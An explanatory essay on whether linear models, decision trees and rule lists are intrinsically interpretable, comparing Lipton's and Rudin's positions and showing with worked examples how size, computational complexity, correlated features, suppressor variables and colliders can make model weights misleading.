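# Do Intrinsically Interpretable Models Exist, and Can Apparent Interpretability Mislead?

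## What it means to call a model interpretable

An intrinsically interpretable model is a predictive model that a person can understand from its own structure, without a second model to explain it. Researchers usually give the label to linear models, decision trees and short lists of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use such models because they "provide their own explanations" and those explanations are true to what the model computes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. Whether the two positions contradict each other depends on what each writer means by "interpretable", and on whether the claim is about a whole class of models or particular members of it.

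The models are old. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the use of linear regression to Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and work on decision rules and trees to the middle of the twentieth. Interpretability began to grow quickly as a research field only around 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and models that nobody could read became popular.

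### The models under dispute

All of them come from supervised learning. A training algorithm takes past cases with known outcomes, such as loans and whether each borrower repaid, and fits a function that predicts the outcome of a new case from its features. A feature is one input to the model, such as the borrower's age or number of late payments.

A linear model computes a weighted sum of the features:

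f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here β is a fixed starting value, and the model multiplies each feature by a weight w. In an invented credit score, everyone starts at 500, gains 5 points per year of average account age, loses 40 per late payment, and loses 2 for each percentage point of available credit in use. An applicant whose accounts are eight years old on average, with one late payment and 30 per cent of the credit in use, scores 500 + 40 − 40 − 60 = 440. A linear model is sparse if most of its weights are zero. A sparse model with whole-number weights is called a scoring system, and physicians have designed hundreds of these by hand.

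A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions. A lender might check first whether the applicant has more than two late payments. If so, the next question is whether more than half the available credit is in use; if not, it is whether the oldest account is less than a year old. Two answers lead to one of four leaves, and each leaf carries a prediction. In symbols,

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

where the Rᵢ are the regions into which the questions divide all possible applicants, cᵢ is the prediction for region i, and I equals 1 if the applicant falls in that region and 0 otherwise. Every applicant falls in exactly one region, so the sum merely picks out one number.

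A rule list is a chain of if-then rules that the user tries in order until one applies. Rudin gives a complete one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. Its three rules, in order, predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three prior offences. If none of them applies, the list predicts no arrest.

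A generalized additive model keeps the sum of the linear model and replaces each weight with a curve:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In a credit model of this form, the curve for account age might rise steeply over the first five years and then flatten, which a single weight cannot express. The features' contributions stay separate, as Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability*, a philosopher's study of what makes such models understandable. If one feature changes and the others stay fixed, their values do not affect how much the output changes.

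A black box is a model whose workings people cannot see. This can be because the model is too complex, as with a deep neural network, or because it is secret. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, is a trade secret, although Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) counts access as part of interpretability, because nobody can interpret a model they cannot access, however simple its mechanism.

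The last term is the surrogate, a simple model fitted to the outputs of another model. For example, a four-leaf tree might imitate a neural network's loan decisions. People then read the tree to learn about the network, and what they learn depends on how good the imitation is.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton objects that papers call their models interpretable without explaining what the word means. He divides the term into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a model after training. He considers transparency at the level of the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

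A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The invented credit score qualifies easily because it needs only three multiplications and a little addition. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. A decision tree may have a great many nodes but a short path for any one case, so a person could trace a single prediction without being able to survey the whole model. Lipton suggests treating these two abilities as subtypes of simulatability.

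Decomposability requires each of a model's inputs, parameters and calculations to have an intuitive meaning. A node in a medical decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight might represent the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered features does not meet this requirement. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) includes the same condition in its definition of interpretability, which covers both the model's structure and its variables, because a threshold on a transformed variable may mean nothing to the person who has to apply it.

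A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, and vice versa. Suppose the lender replaces the three features of the credit score with "component 1", "component 2" and "component 3", produced by statistically compressing the applicant's records. Anyone can still do the sum by hand, but they won't know what the components mean. In a linear model with thousands of plainly named features, every part has a meaning, but there are too many parts for a person to work through in an afternoon.

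Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning offers no such guarantee. This can matter to a lender that retrains its score every month, but it matters little to an applicant trying to understand the finished score, so algorithmic transparency plays only a small part in the debate over interpretable models. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

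Humans do offer post-hoc explanations. A person decides and then gives reasons, and these may be distinct processes. For machine learning models, post-hoc explanations include generated text, pictures of what a network has learned, lists of similar past cases ("this tumour resembles these others") and surrogate models. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second, trained on explanations from human players, describes the strategy in words. The description may be plausible but lack faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes. An intrinsically interpretable model cannot have this particular mismatch because the model itself is the explanation, which is the advantage Rudin has in mind.

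But Rudin herself uses "interpretable" more loosely than any of Lipton's three senses. She holds that no all-purpose definition can exist. She writes that an interpretable model is usually one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. They might require, for instance, that predicted risk never falls as the number of prior offences rises. Her spectrum runs from models in which a person sees how all the features act together to models under only a light constraint. A lightly constrained model could easily fail both simulatability and decomposability. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, make the audience part of the definition. They call a model explainable if it has an accurate representation, in a language its audience understands, that serves the audience's purpose. By this definition,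 a formula might be explainable to a statistician but not to a patient.

Lipton concluded from this variety that the term is "ill-defined" and that claims using it have a "quasi-scientific character". Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, still call current research "fundamentally ill-posed", arguing that existing definitions do not explain how to design an interpretable model. In an earlier version of his paper, Räz (2022) answers Lipton by comparing interpretable models to mathematical proofs. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, yet they can check whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, people understand a linear model through its formula and a tree through the way it divides up the cases, and in each instance they can state clearly what they have understood. The analogy works well for a particular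 model, but less well when a writer calls a class of models interpretable without saying which kind of understanding is meant, which is what Lipton was criticizing.

### Understanding a model, and understanding the world with it

Räz usefully distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. Understanding of a model is a grasp of the function it computes. Someone who has it can infer how changing an input would affect the output, or foresee the model's general behaviour without calculating. This understanding comes in degrees. Understanding with a model means using the model to learn about whatever the data came from, such as borrowers or patients. Räz's account of interpretability deals only with understanding of a model. Rudin similarly says that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

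A borrower can understand and predict her credit score, yet the score can change when her ability to repay does not. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which converts a linear model's weighted sum into a probability. According to Lipton, it cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. The features include the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the average age of accounts. Suppose the applicant with 440 points on the invented score knows the whole formula. She asks her bank to double her credit limit and keeps spending as before. The share of her credit in use drops from 30 to 15 per cent, and her score rises to 470, as she predicted, though her income and habits have not changed. Lipton notes that such manoeuvres do not fundamentally change a person's ability to pay a debt.

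She has understood the model completely, but she cannot learn from it why borrowers who use little of their credit have tended to repay. Perhaps cautious people both borrow less and repay more reliably, or perhaps banks give high limits to customers who were already safe. The weight is −2 under either explanation, and only evidence about borrowers and banks could decide between them. If enough applicants copy her, the score may also lose its predictive power, even though the formula will be just as easy to read.

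Gambhir and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in physics but use different terms. They use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's structure and "explainability" to mean being able to connect that structure with scientific knowledge, which is not what Lipton means by post-hoc explanation. In their sense, Newton's law of gravitation would be equally interpretable with any value for the gravitational constant. Astronomers also have some formulas for the density of dark matter haloes in which they know how each parameter affects the curve but cannot explain why the curve has that shape. Merry and colleagues make the general point that "a model can be inherently explainable but wrong."

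Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn about the world from a model they do not understand. Emily Sullivan holds that they can. On her view, which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows how individual preferences could produce divided neighbourhoods. The model helps people understand an actual city only if there is evidence that those preferences operate there. Räz and Claus Beisbart have challenged her conclusion that people already understand machine learning models well enough to learn about the world with them. On either view, being able to read a formula does not provide evidence that connects it to the world.

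The distinction also separates Lipton's two objections to linear models. One is that a model can have too many features to take in, which is about understanding of the model. The other is that the weights can shift with the choice of features. Räz classes this as a problem of understanding with the model. He accepts that it is a real problem but leaves it outside his definition of interpretability.

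### Three claims that the dispute runs together

"Simple models are interpretable" can mean that every model of a simple class is interpretable. Plenty of recent work reads that way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes intrinsically interpretable models as "transparent by design" and gives linear models as an example, with no condition on their size. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) calls decision trees inherently interpretable because they define rules. A single linear model or tree that nobody can understand would be enough to refute a claim of this kind.

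Lipton denies this claim. In 2016 he "suggest[s]" that none of the simple classes is intrinsically interpretable, but in the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) he asserts it. His reason in both versions is that large enough members of each class could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Räz likewise writes that trees of unlimited size "are not intrinsically interpretable", and in the same paper treats small trees as an exemplary case of interpretability.

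A much weaker claim is that some linear models, trees or rule lists are interpretable. One convincing example would establish it, provided its advocate says who the reader is and what the reader can do with the model. Rudin's rule list for predicting arrests is a candidate. Another is PREDICT, a heart-risk model with 12 predictors that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. Merry and colleagues set out to explain it in full.

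The third claim is that no model in practical use is interpretable. A single interpretable model in use at a clinic would refute it. Lipton does not make this claim, and his argument about classes could not establish it, since that would take a survey of the models that banks, courts and clinics use. Readers can easily infer the third claim by mistake if they take "decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable" to mean that no individual tree is interpretable.

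Rudin's recommendation requires only that some models are interpretable and, as she also claims, that these are often as accurate as black boxes. Lipton's denial concerns whole classes of models, so the two positions are compatible. Someone who accepts both still has to check whether the readers of a particular tree or score can understand it.

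## Can a whole class of models be interpretable?

Lipton makes his argument from size in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a model fully, a person must be able to simulate it in reasonable time.
2. Human cognition is limited, so any plausible meaning of "reasonable" sets a ceiling on the amount of calculation.
3. Nothing in the definition of a linear model, a rule list or a decision tree limits its size.
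4. Therefore each class contains models above the ceiling, and a model is not interpretable merely because it belongs to the class.

The conclusion follows, and the third premise is plainly true. A critic could reject the first, since a person might understand every part of a model without ever working through the whole calculation. Lipton's separate answer to this objection is that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can take raw or lightly processed data. The linear model's inputs may then mean less to a reader than the network's.

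### Three models and their sizes

A linear model with 10,000 weights requires 10,000 multiplications and as many additions to make one prediction. A person who took ten seconds for each multiplication and the addition that follows it would need almost 28 hours without a break. So if "interpretable" means simulatable, not every linear model is interpretable.

A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters: six weights from the inputs to the hidden units, three from the hidden units to the output, and a constant for each of the four units. If the hidden units are of a common type that replaces negative values with zero, a prediction takes nine multiplications, nine additions and three checks for a negative number. A person could do this with a pencil in a few minutes. So some networks are easier to simulate than some linear models, as Lipton says.

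The argument does not apply to small models such as the credit score with three features, so a defender of simple models could claim only that linear models *with at most ten features* are interpretable. That may well be true, but much of the reason would be their small size, and small neural networks could count as interpretable for the same reason.

Membership of a class can still guarantee that a particular question is easy to answer. In every linear model, raising a feature by one unit while the others stay fixed changes the weighted sum by exactly that feature's weight. A reader who wants to know the effect of one feature among 10,000 only has to look up its weight. Answering the same question takes some work even for the network with 13 parameters. No single number in it gives the effect of an input, because that effect can depend on the value of the other input.

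Decision trees complicate the first premise because a tree can be very large even though each prediction uses only a few of its tests. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests, but each applicant goes through only ten of them. With ten more levels, the tree would have over a million tests and each applicant would go through twenty. Even in the smaller tree, a borrower can see why the lender refused her by following her own ten answers, but a regulator who wants to know whether the tree ever refuses people because of their postcode may have to look at all 1,023 tests.

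Some linear models have the same gap. A spam filter might have a weight for each of 10,000 words, but scoring a sixty-word message takes at most sixty additions. The 28-hour calculation assumes that most features are non-zero, which is common in medical or financial records but rare in text.

### How much size slows people down

The second premise is about people, so it needs evidence from people. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested how well people could use decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules without a fixed order. The hand-written rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. To study size, the researchers used sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's conclusion. Participants had to work out the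 model's recommendation, check one they were given, or decide whether changing one input would make a recommendation right or wrong.

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept 367 for the analysis, including 128 from the two experiments on size. Each additional line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so a set of ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than a set of two. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy.

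Other kinds of complexity mattered more. Each newly defined concept in a set added about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people were also faster when a rule spelled out a concept's definition than when it used a name defined on a separate line. In the experiments on size, questions about a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than plain simulation and led to more wrong answers. A count of rules or weights is therefore a rough guide to the effort needed to use a model. Lage reports a similar difficulty in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, where a system used human responses to choose among models and the results tended to favour different measures of simplicity on different datasets.

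The experiment supports the idea that effort grows with size, but it did not find a maximum size that people can handle. Ten lines is a small model, and nobody can safely extrapolate from it to 5,000 lines. Accuracy probably stayed steady because the instructions put accuracy before speed, so people could take more time over longer sets. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that a time limit greatly reduced accuracy in pilot studies.

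More than half of the recruits failed the practice questions and were excluded. Some were probably rushing to collect their payment, but the researchers acknowledge that the models may have been hard for lay people. The finding of steady accuracy therefore applies only to people who had already shown they could read a decision set.

### Which questions are easy to answer about which models

Lipton compares an enormous linear model with a tiny network, which leaves open whether the simple classes have an advantage at equal size. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, approached this by studying how fast the work of answering a question about a model grows with the model's size. A question is tractable for a class if some algorithm always answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's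 size. One class counts as more interpretable than another for a given question if that question belongs to an easier category of problems for the first class than for the second. The framework covers models whose features and outputs are all yes or no.

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

5a + 3b + 2c + d ≥ 6

where each letter is 1 if the applicant has a certain favourable trait and 0 otherwise. An applicant with all four traits scores 11. To find how few traits she would have to lose before the lender refused her, start with the heaviest. Without a she still has 6 points, and without a and b she has 3, so the answer is two.

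A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. To find the smallest one for this applicant, we start again with the heaviest trait. Trait a alone guarantees only 5 points, but a and b together guarantee 8, so two traits are enough. For any linear classifier, we can answer both questions by sorting the features by how strongly they support the prediction and working down the list.

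Sorting does not help count how many of the sixteen possible applicants the lender would approve. Eight combinations of weights reach 6, so the lender would approve eight applicants. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method counts the approved ones exactly and efficiently in every case. This count is easy for a tree. A leaf three tests down covers one eighth of all possible applicants, so adding up the shares of the approving leaves gives the total share approved.

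For trees, the difficult task is instead finding the smallest set of an applicant's features that guarantees her prediction. The tests on her path through the tree guarantee it, but fewer features may be enough, and the search for the smallest set can become unmanageable as the tree grows.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended this approach to questions about a whole model. The table lists four results from Barceló and colleagues and one from this paper, on the smallest set of features that determines every prediction.

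| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse this prediction? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Do these feature values guarantee this prediction? | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason for this prediction? | NP-complete | tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many possible cases get a "yes"? | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |
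| What is the smallest set of features that settles every prediction? | tractable | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The technical labels refer to problems that have no efficient general solution if standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP are true. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder than NP-complete ones.

Neural networks are never easier to interpret than trees or linear classifiers, which fits the common belief about them. Whether trees or linear classifiers are easier depends on the question. Linear classifiers are easier for finding the smallest reason for one prediction, and trees are easier for counting cases. For finding the smallest set of features that determines every prediction, linear classifiers are in the same category of difficulty as neural networks.

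A small example shows why linear classifiers do badly on that last question. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 4a + 4b + c ≥ 4, where each trait is 0 or 1. Trait c has a positive weight but never affects a decision, because it could do so only if a and b together contributed exactly 3 points, and they can contribute only 0, 4 or 8. A reader who looks at the weights would naturally conclude that c matters a little. Finding out that it doesn't requires checking whether any combination of the other traits leaves the score just short enough of the threshold for c to make up the difference, and with many features this is a famously hard problem.

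Bassan and colleagues showed an easy way to find a minimal set of features that determines all of a tree's predictions. They proved that any model whose output is not constant has exactly one such set. One can therefore start with all the features and go through them in any order, removing each one if the remaining ones still determine every prediction. By contrast, there may be an exponential number of minimal sets that determine a single prediction, known as minimal sufficient reasons.

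Barceló and colleagues also found that counting becomes tractable for linear classifiers if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a hand-made scoring system, and that an efficient algorithm can always closely approximate the count. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for neural networks. Using a finer measure of difficulty and another standard but unproven type of assumption, they also showed that the smallest change is harder to find for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with 6.

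These theorems are about algorithms, so a tractable question can still be too hard for a person. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a linear classifier with 10,000 weights is tractable because a computer can sort the weights in a fraction of a second, but nobody would find it by reading them. An intractable question can also be easy when the model is small, since a tree with four features has only sixteen subsets to try. The results describe the worst case as models grow without limit, and Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability. They do rule out, within their framework, a single ranking of the three classes that holds for every question.

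### Tests to replace intuition

If a model's class does not settle whether it is interpretable, researchers need another test. Merry and colleagues propose one that applies to models of any class. They represent the model as a graph of operations. Anyone who claims that the model is explainable must then say what each part does, give evidence that it does so, and explain how the parts combine, up to the whole model. Passing this test is sufficient for a model to be inherently explainable but not necessary, so a model that fails may still be explainable in some other way.

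Merry and colleagues' hardest case is a regression with 10,000 features. It is easy to explain how much each feature adds per unit, and easy to state that the model sums all 10,000 contributions. They call that second statement "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous", because the audience learns from it only that the model is linear. The model might count as interpretable if its features fell into meaningful groups, such as demographics, laboratory values and medications, but 10,000 automatically generated features may have no such groups.

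A sparse neural network could be easier to interpret. If a neuron connects to only three of the sixteen neurons in the next layer, the missing connections suggest where one meaningful part of the network ends and another begins. The paper's main text argues that this is possible but doesn't explain any particular network.

Dense networks lack such boundaries, and this makes their meaningful parts hard to find, more than the number of possible subsets does. A network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, and Merry and colleagues point out that these have about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets to search. A linear regression with 336 features has just as many, but nobody needs to search them because each connection already has a meaning by itself.

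Merry and colleagues also treat decision trees too generously. They allow that a single path may be hard to describe, but they accept "exactly one path applies to each case" as an explanation of how the paths combine. That sentence is true of every decision tree, including one with 1,024 leaves, and it is no more informative than "all the features add up". If vacuous statements cannot make a large regression interpretable, they should not make a large tree interpretable either.

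The researchers apply the criterion to PREDICT, the heart-risk model from New Zealand. Their explanation contains twelve claims about single predictors, for instance that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8 per cent. Four more claims combine the predictors into clinical groups, and one describes the model as a whole. The researchers drafted the explanation with generative AI and checked it against the original publications. They wrote it for academics experienced with predictive models, so it does not establish that a family doctor or a patient can understand PREDICT. They also treat readers' acceptance of the explanation as evidence for it, but acceptance is weaker evidence than a test of whether readers can predict what the model will do.

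Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability in terms of prediction. A model is interpretable to a user if both reach the same result for every possible input, with the features translated into terms the user knows. If they agree on only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable, so interpretability comes in degrees.

This is more precise than an appeal to intuition, but it has odd consequences. The definition does not limit the user's time, so a patient person with a calculator makes the model with 10,000 weights interpretable. It also does not require the user to reason as the model does. A network that always correctly judges whether a handwritten digit is even would count as interpretable to anyone who can read digits, because they could predict its outputs without knowing how it works. The definition covers whether a user can predict a model's outputs, which is only part of what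 Lipton means by simulatability.

The test is also impossible to carry out directly for most models. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases to compare. Barbiero and colleagues propose reducing this number by designing models that predict from a few concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. The concepts must then keep the relevant information and mean what their labels suggest.

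Both proposals make interpretability relative to an audience. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, go further and reject the division between intrinsically interpretable models and those that need explanation afterwards. In their view, every model is explainable to some degree, and how hard it is to explain depends on how its complexity compares with the cognitive load a user can handle. They concede that no metric yet measures this.

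Even if interpretability is relative to the user, a claim that a model is interpretable can be false once its author names the reader, the task and the time allowed. Without those details, the label may not distinguish anything. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, and if every model is interpretable to some possible user, then every model earns the label. Lage and colleagues specified roughly these details for decision sets, and a lender could do the same for a tree of depth 10. A loan officer might be able to use the tree to explain one refusal in five minutes, while an auditor with a day might fail to find every path that treats two postcodes differently.

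## What the weights of a linear model tell a reader

In a linear model, f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, each weight states how much the output changes if its feature rises by one unit and the rest stay fixed:

f(x₁, …, xⱼ + 1, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ) = wⱼ

In the invented credit score, the weight on late payments is −40, so one more late payment lowers any applicant's score by 40 points. This follows from the formula alone, whatever is true of borrowers. Readers usually want to learn more than this from a weight. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) give the standard reading, in which a weight's size is the strength of the feature's influence on the prediction and its sign is the direction. They add that this reading assumes uncorrelated features, and that correlation is inevitable in most practical situations.

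Räz gives four reasons why people can grasp linear models. The function has a simple shape, which is a straight line for one feature, a plane for two and a hyperplane for more. Each weight translates directly into how the function behaves, unlike the parameters of a deep network. The features' contributions add up. And the same change in a feature produces the same change in the output everywhere, which is true of no other kind of model. Räz concedes that nobody can fully picture a model with four or more features, but he doesn't think this makes such models unintelligible, so the shape can't be the main reason.

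The last property matters most, because it lets a person learn the whole function from a few trials. Suppose a lender keeps the credit formula secret but lets people score imaginary applicants. Someone who scores one applicant, then raises each of the three features in turn, can calculate every number in the formula from the four scores. A decision tree's behaviour in one region, by contrast, gives no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

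Logistic regression, the method that FICO uses, only partly keeps this property. Its weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds, so a weight of 0.69 means that one more unit of the feature doubles the odds. The weight is the same for every borrower, but its effect on the probability of default depends on the borrower's starting risk. Doubling the odds raises a 1 per cent risk to about 2 per cent and a 50 per cent risk to about 67 per cent.

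All of this concerns understanding the model, rather than using it to understand the world. Most of the trouble with reading weights arises because a reader can always hold the other features fixed in the formula, but often can't do so among actual patients or borrowers.

### When a feature is missing

Lipton observes that a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. An invented population illustrates this, with 1,000 old people, most of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, most of them not.

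| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The vaccinated have half the risk of the unvaccinated in both age groups. Yet a linear model whose only feature is vaccination gives it a weight of +2.6 percentage points, the difference between 8.2 and 5.6. With age as a second feature, the best-fitting model is

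risk = 2.9 − 5.5 · vaccinated + 13.5 · old

and the vaccine's weight is now −5.5. The two weights differ because 80 per cent of the vaccinated are old, against 20 per cent of the unvaccinated. Being old adds 13.5 points, and 60 per cent of 13.5 is 8.1, which turns −5.5 into +2.6. In the smaller model the vaccine's weight includes a share of the effect of age.

Räz replies that in such cases the reader has still understood the function and has only drawn a wrong inference about the world. For some purposes, understanding the function is enough. An insurer that knows its customers' vaccination status but not their ages should expect more flu claims from the vaccinated, and 2.6 points is the right figure to use. The same number would badly mislead a health minister deciding whether to buy vaccines. Reading the small model more carefully wouldn't help the minister, because nothing in it indicates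 that age is missing.

The larger model isn't quite right either. Its weight of −5.5 is the average of a 10-point difference among the old and a 1-point difference among the young, so it describes neither group. It also predicts a flu risk of −2.6 per cent for vaccinated young people. In this case a reader does find a fault by reading the model, since adding two of the weights gives that figure.

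### When two features carry the same information

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once as stated on the form (x₁) and once as reported by the employer (x₂), and the two figures agree for every past applicant. Then the data cannot distinguish between these three models:

- 2x₁
- x₁ + x₂
- 5x₁ − 3x₂

Each model gives twice the income whenever the two figures agree, and so does any other pair of weights that adds up to 2. But a new applicant may have lost her job and still put her old salary on the form. In that case, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the models give 2, 1 and 5. A reader of the third model would also conclude that employers' reports of high income count against applicants, though the data contain no evidence for this.

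Lipton's point that training a linear model converges to a unique solution does not hold for such data. Statisticians often restore uniqueness by penalising large weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours x₁ + x₂ over 2x₁, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². A penalty on their absolute size tends to drop redundant features, though for exact duplicates it penalises 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ equally. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, object that such remedies add their own assumptions. For example, if one of two correlated features causes the other, the penalty may remove the cause and keep the effect.

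Rankings of features have the same problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another. In the income example, one training run might produce 2x₁ and the next 2x₂. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so a stable ranking must either misdescribe at least one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

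The difficulty persists when the two features have somewhat different effects. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a test of SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among the features. When the two causal effects differed by 0.10, the order of the features flipped at a rate of 0.48 with one version of SHAP and 0.34 with another.

The defence that the reader understands the function is stronger here than it was for the vaccine. The three income models make the same predictions on every past applicant, so no test on past data would reveal how they differ. A person who reads 5x₁ − 3x₂ can see that the lender will get strange results when the two income figures don't match, and can ask for a different model. But she can't treat the weights as evidence about which record of income matters, because the choice among equally accurate models (called a Rashomon set) may have been an accident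 of training.

### When a feature only cancels noise

A feature can have a large weight without having any relation to what the model predicts. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers about this. Suppose that one electrode picks up a brain signal s together with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, while a second electrode picks up only the disturbance:

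x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, because the subtraction cancels the disturbance and leaves the signal s. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude, although the second electrode, x₂, records none of the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

The uninformative feature can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition to be predicted, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. Similarly, a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus from the activity just after it. Anyone who assumed that the weights show when the brain responded would conclude that it responded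 before the stimulus.

The weight of −1 is the effect of changing the second reading while the rest stay fixed. But a stronger heartbeat changes both readings by the same amount, so the output doesn't change.

Haufe and colleagues contrast two people who might use such a model. The designer of a brain-computer interface that helps a paralysed patient communicate needs to extract the signal as accurately as possible, so x₁ − x₂ is right. A surgeon who wants to avoid damaging a certain brain function needs to know where the signal comes from, and she could cut in the wrong place if she relied on the large weights.

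For the surgeon, the paper offers a conversion. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output ŝ, divided by the variance of the output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

The resulting numbers form an "activation pattern", which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In the heartbeat example, ŝ equals s, so if the signal and the disturbance are independent, the first electrode gets 1 and the second gets 0. When the features are uncorrelated, each pattern value is proportional to the weight times the feature's variance, so the weights have the same signs and zeros as the pattern. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain data rarely meet this condition.

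Some brain researchers now routinely apply the conversion. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses it on a 400-by-400 table of brain connections, on the grounds that the regression weights "cannot be directly interpreted".

### Adding a feature can mislead too

The vaccine example might suggest that weights become more trustworthy as a model gains features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a case in which the opposite happens. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions, and blood glucose follows the rule

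glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Carbohydrates at one breakfast have nothing to do with whether the patient has diabetes. But suppose two patients both have a reading of 129. If one ate 110 grams of carbohydrates, breakfast accounts for the whole reading. If the other ate 10 grams, breakfast accounts for only 4 points, and diabetes is the likely reason for the rest.

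A good model therefore has to account for breakfast. With the paper's figures for noise and the frequency of diabetes, the best logistic regression has a weight of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrates. Each extra gram of carbohydrates multiplies the predicted odds of diabetes by about 0.85. A careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

In the flu data, leaving out age produced a misleading weight, but here the weight on carbohydrates is misleading because the model includes glucose. Without glucose, carbohydrates would get a weight of zero. Glucose is a "collider", a variable with two separate causes, and comparing people with the same glucose level creates an association between those causes. A reader can't tell from the weights alone whether a misleading weight comes from leaving a variable out or including one, so she also has to know which variables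 cause which.

Martin and Haufe build this knowledge into Shapley values, the method from game theory behind SHAP. An ordinary Shapley value averages how much learning a feature's value changes the expected outcome, given various sets of features already observed. Their version treats those other features as set by intervention instead, which removes the collider's effect and gives carbohydrates no importance. It requires a causal diagram, which is unavailable in many applications.

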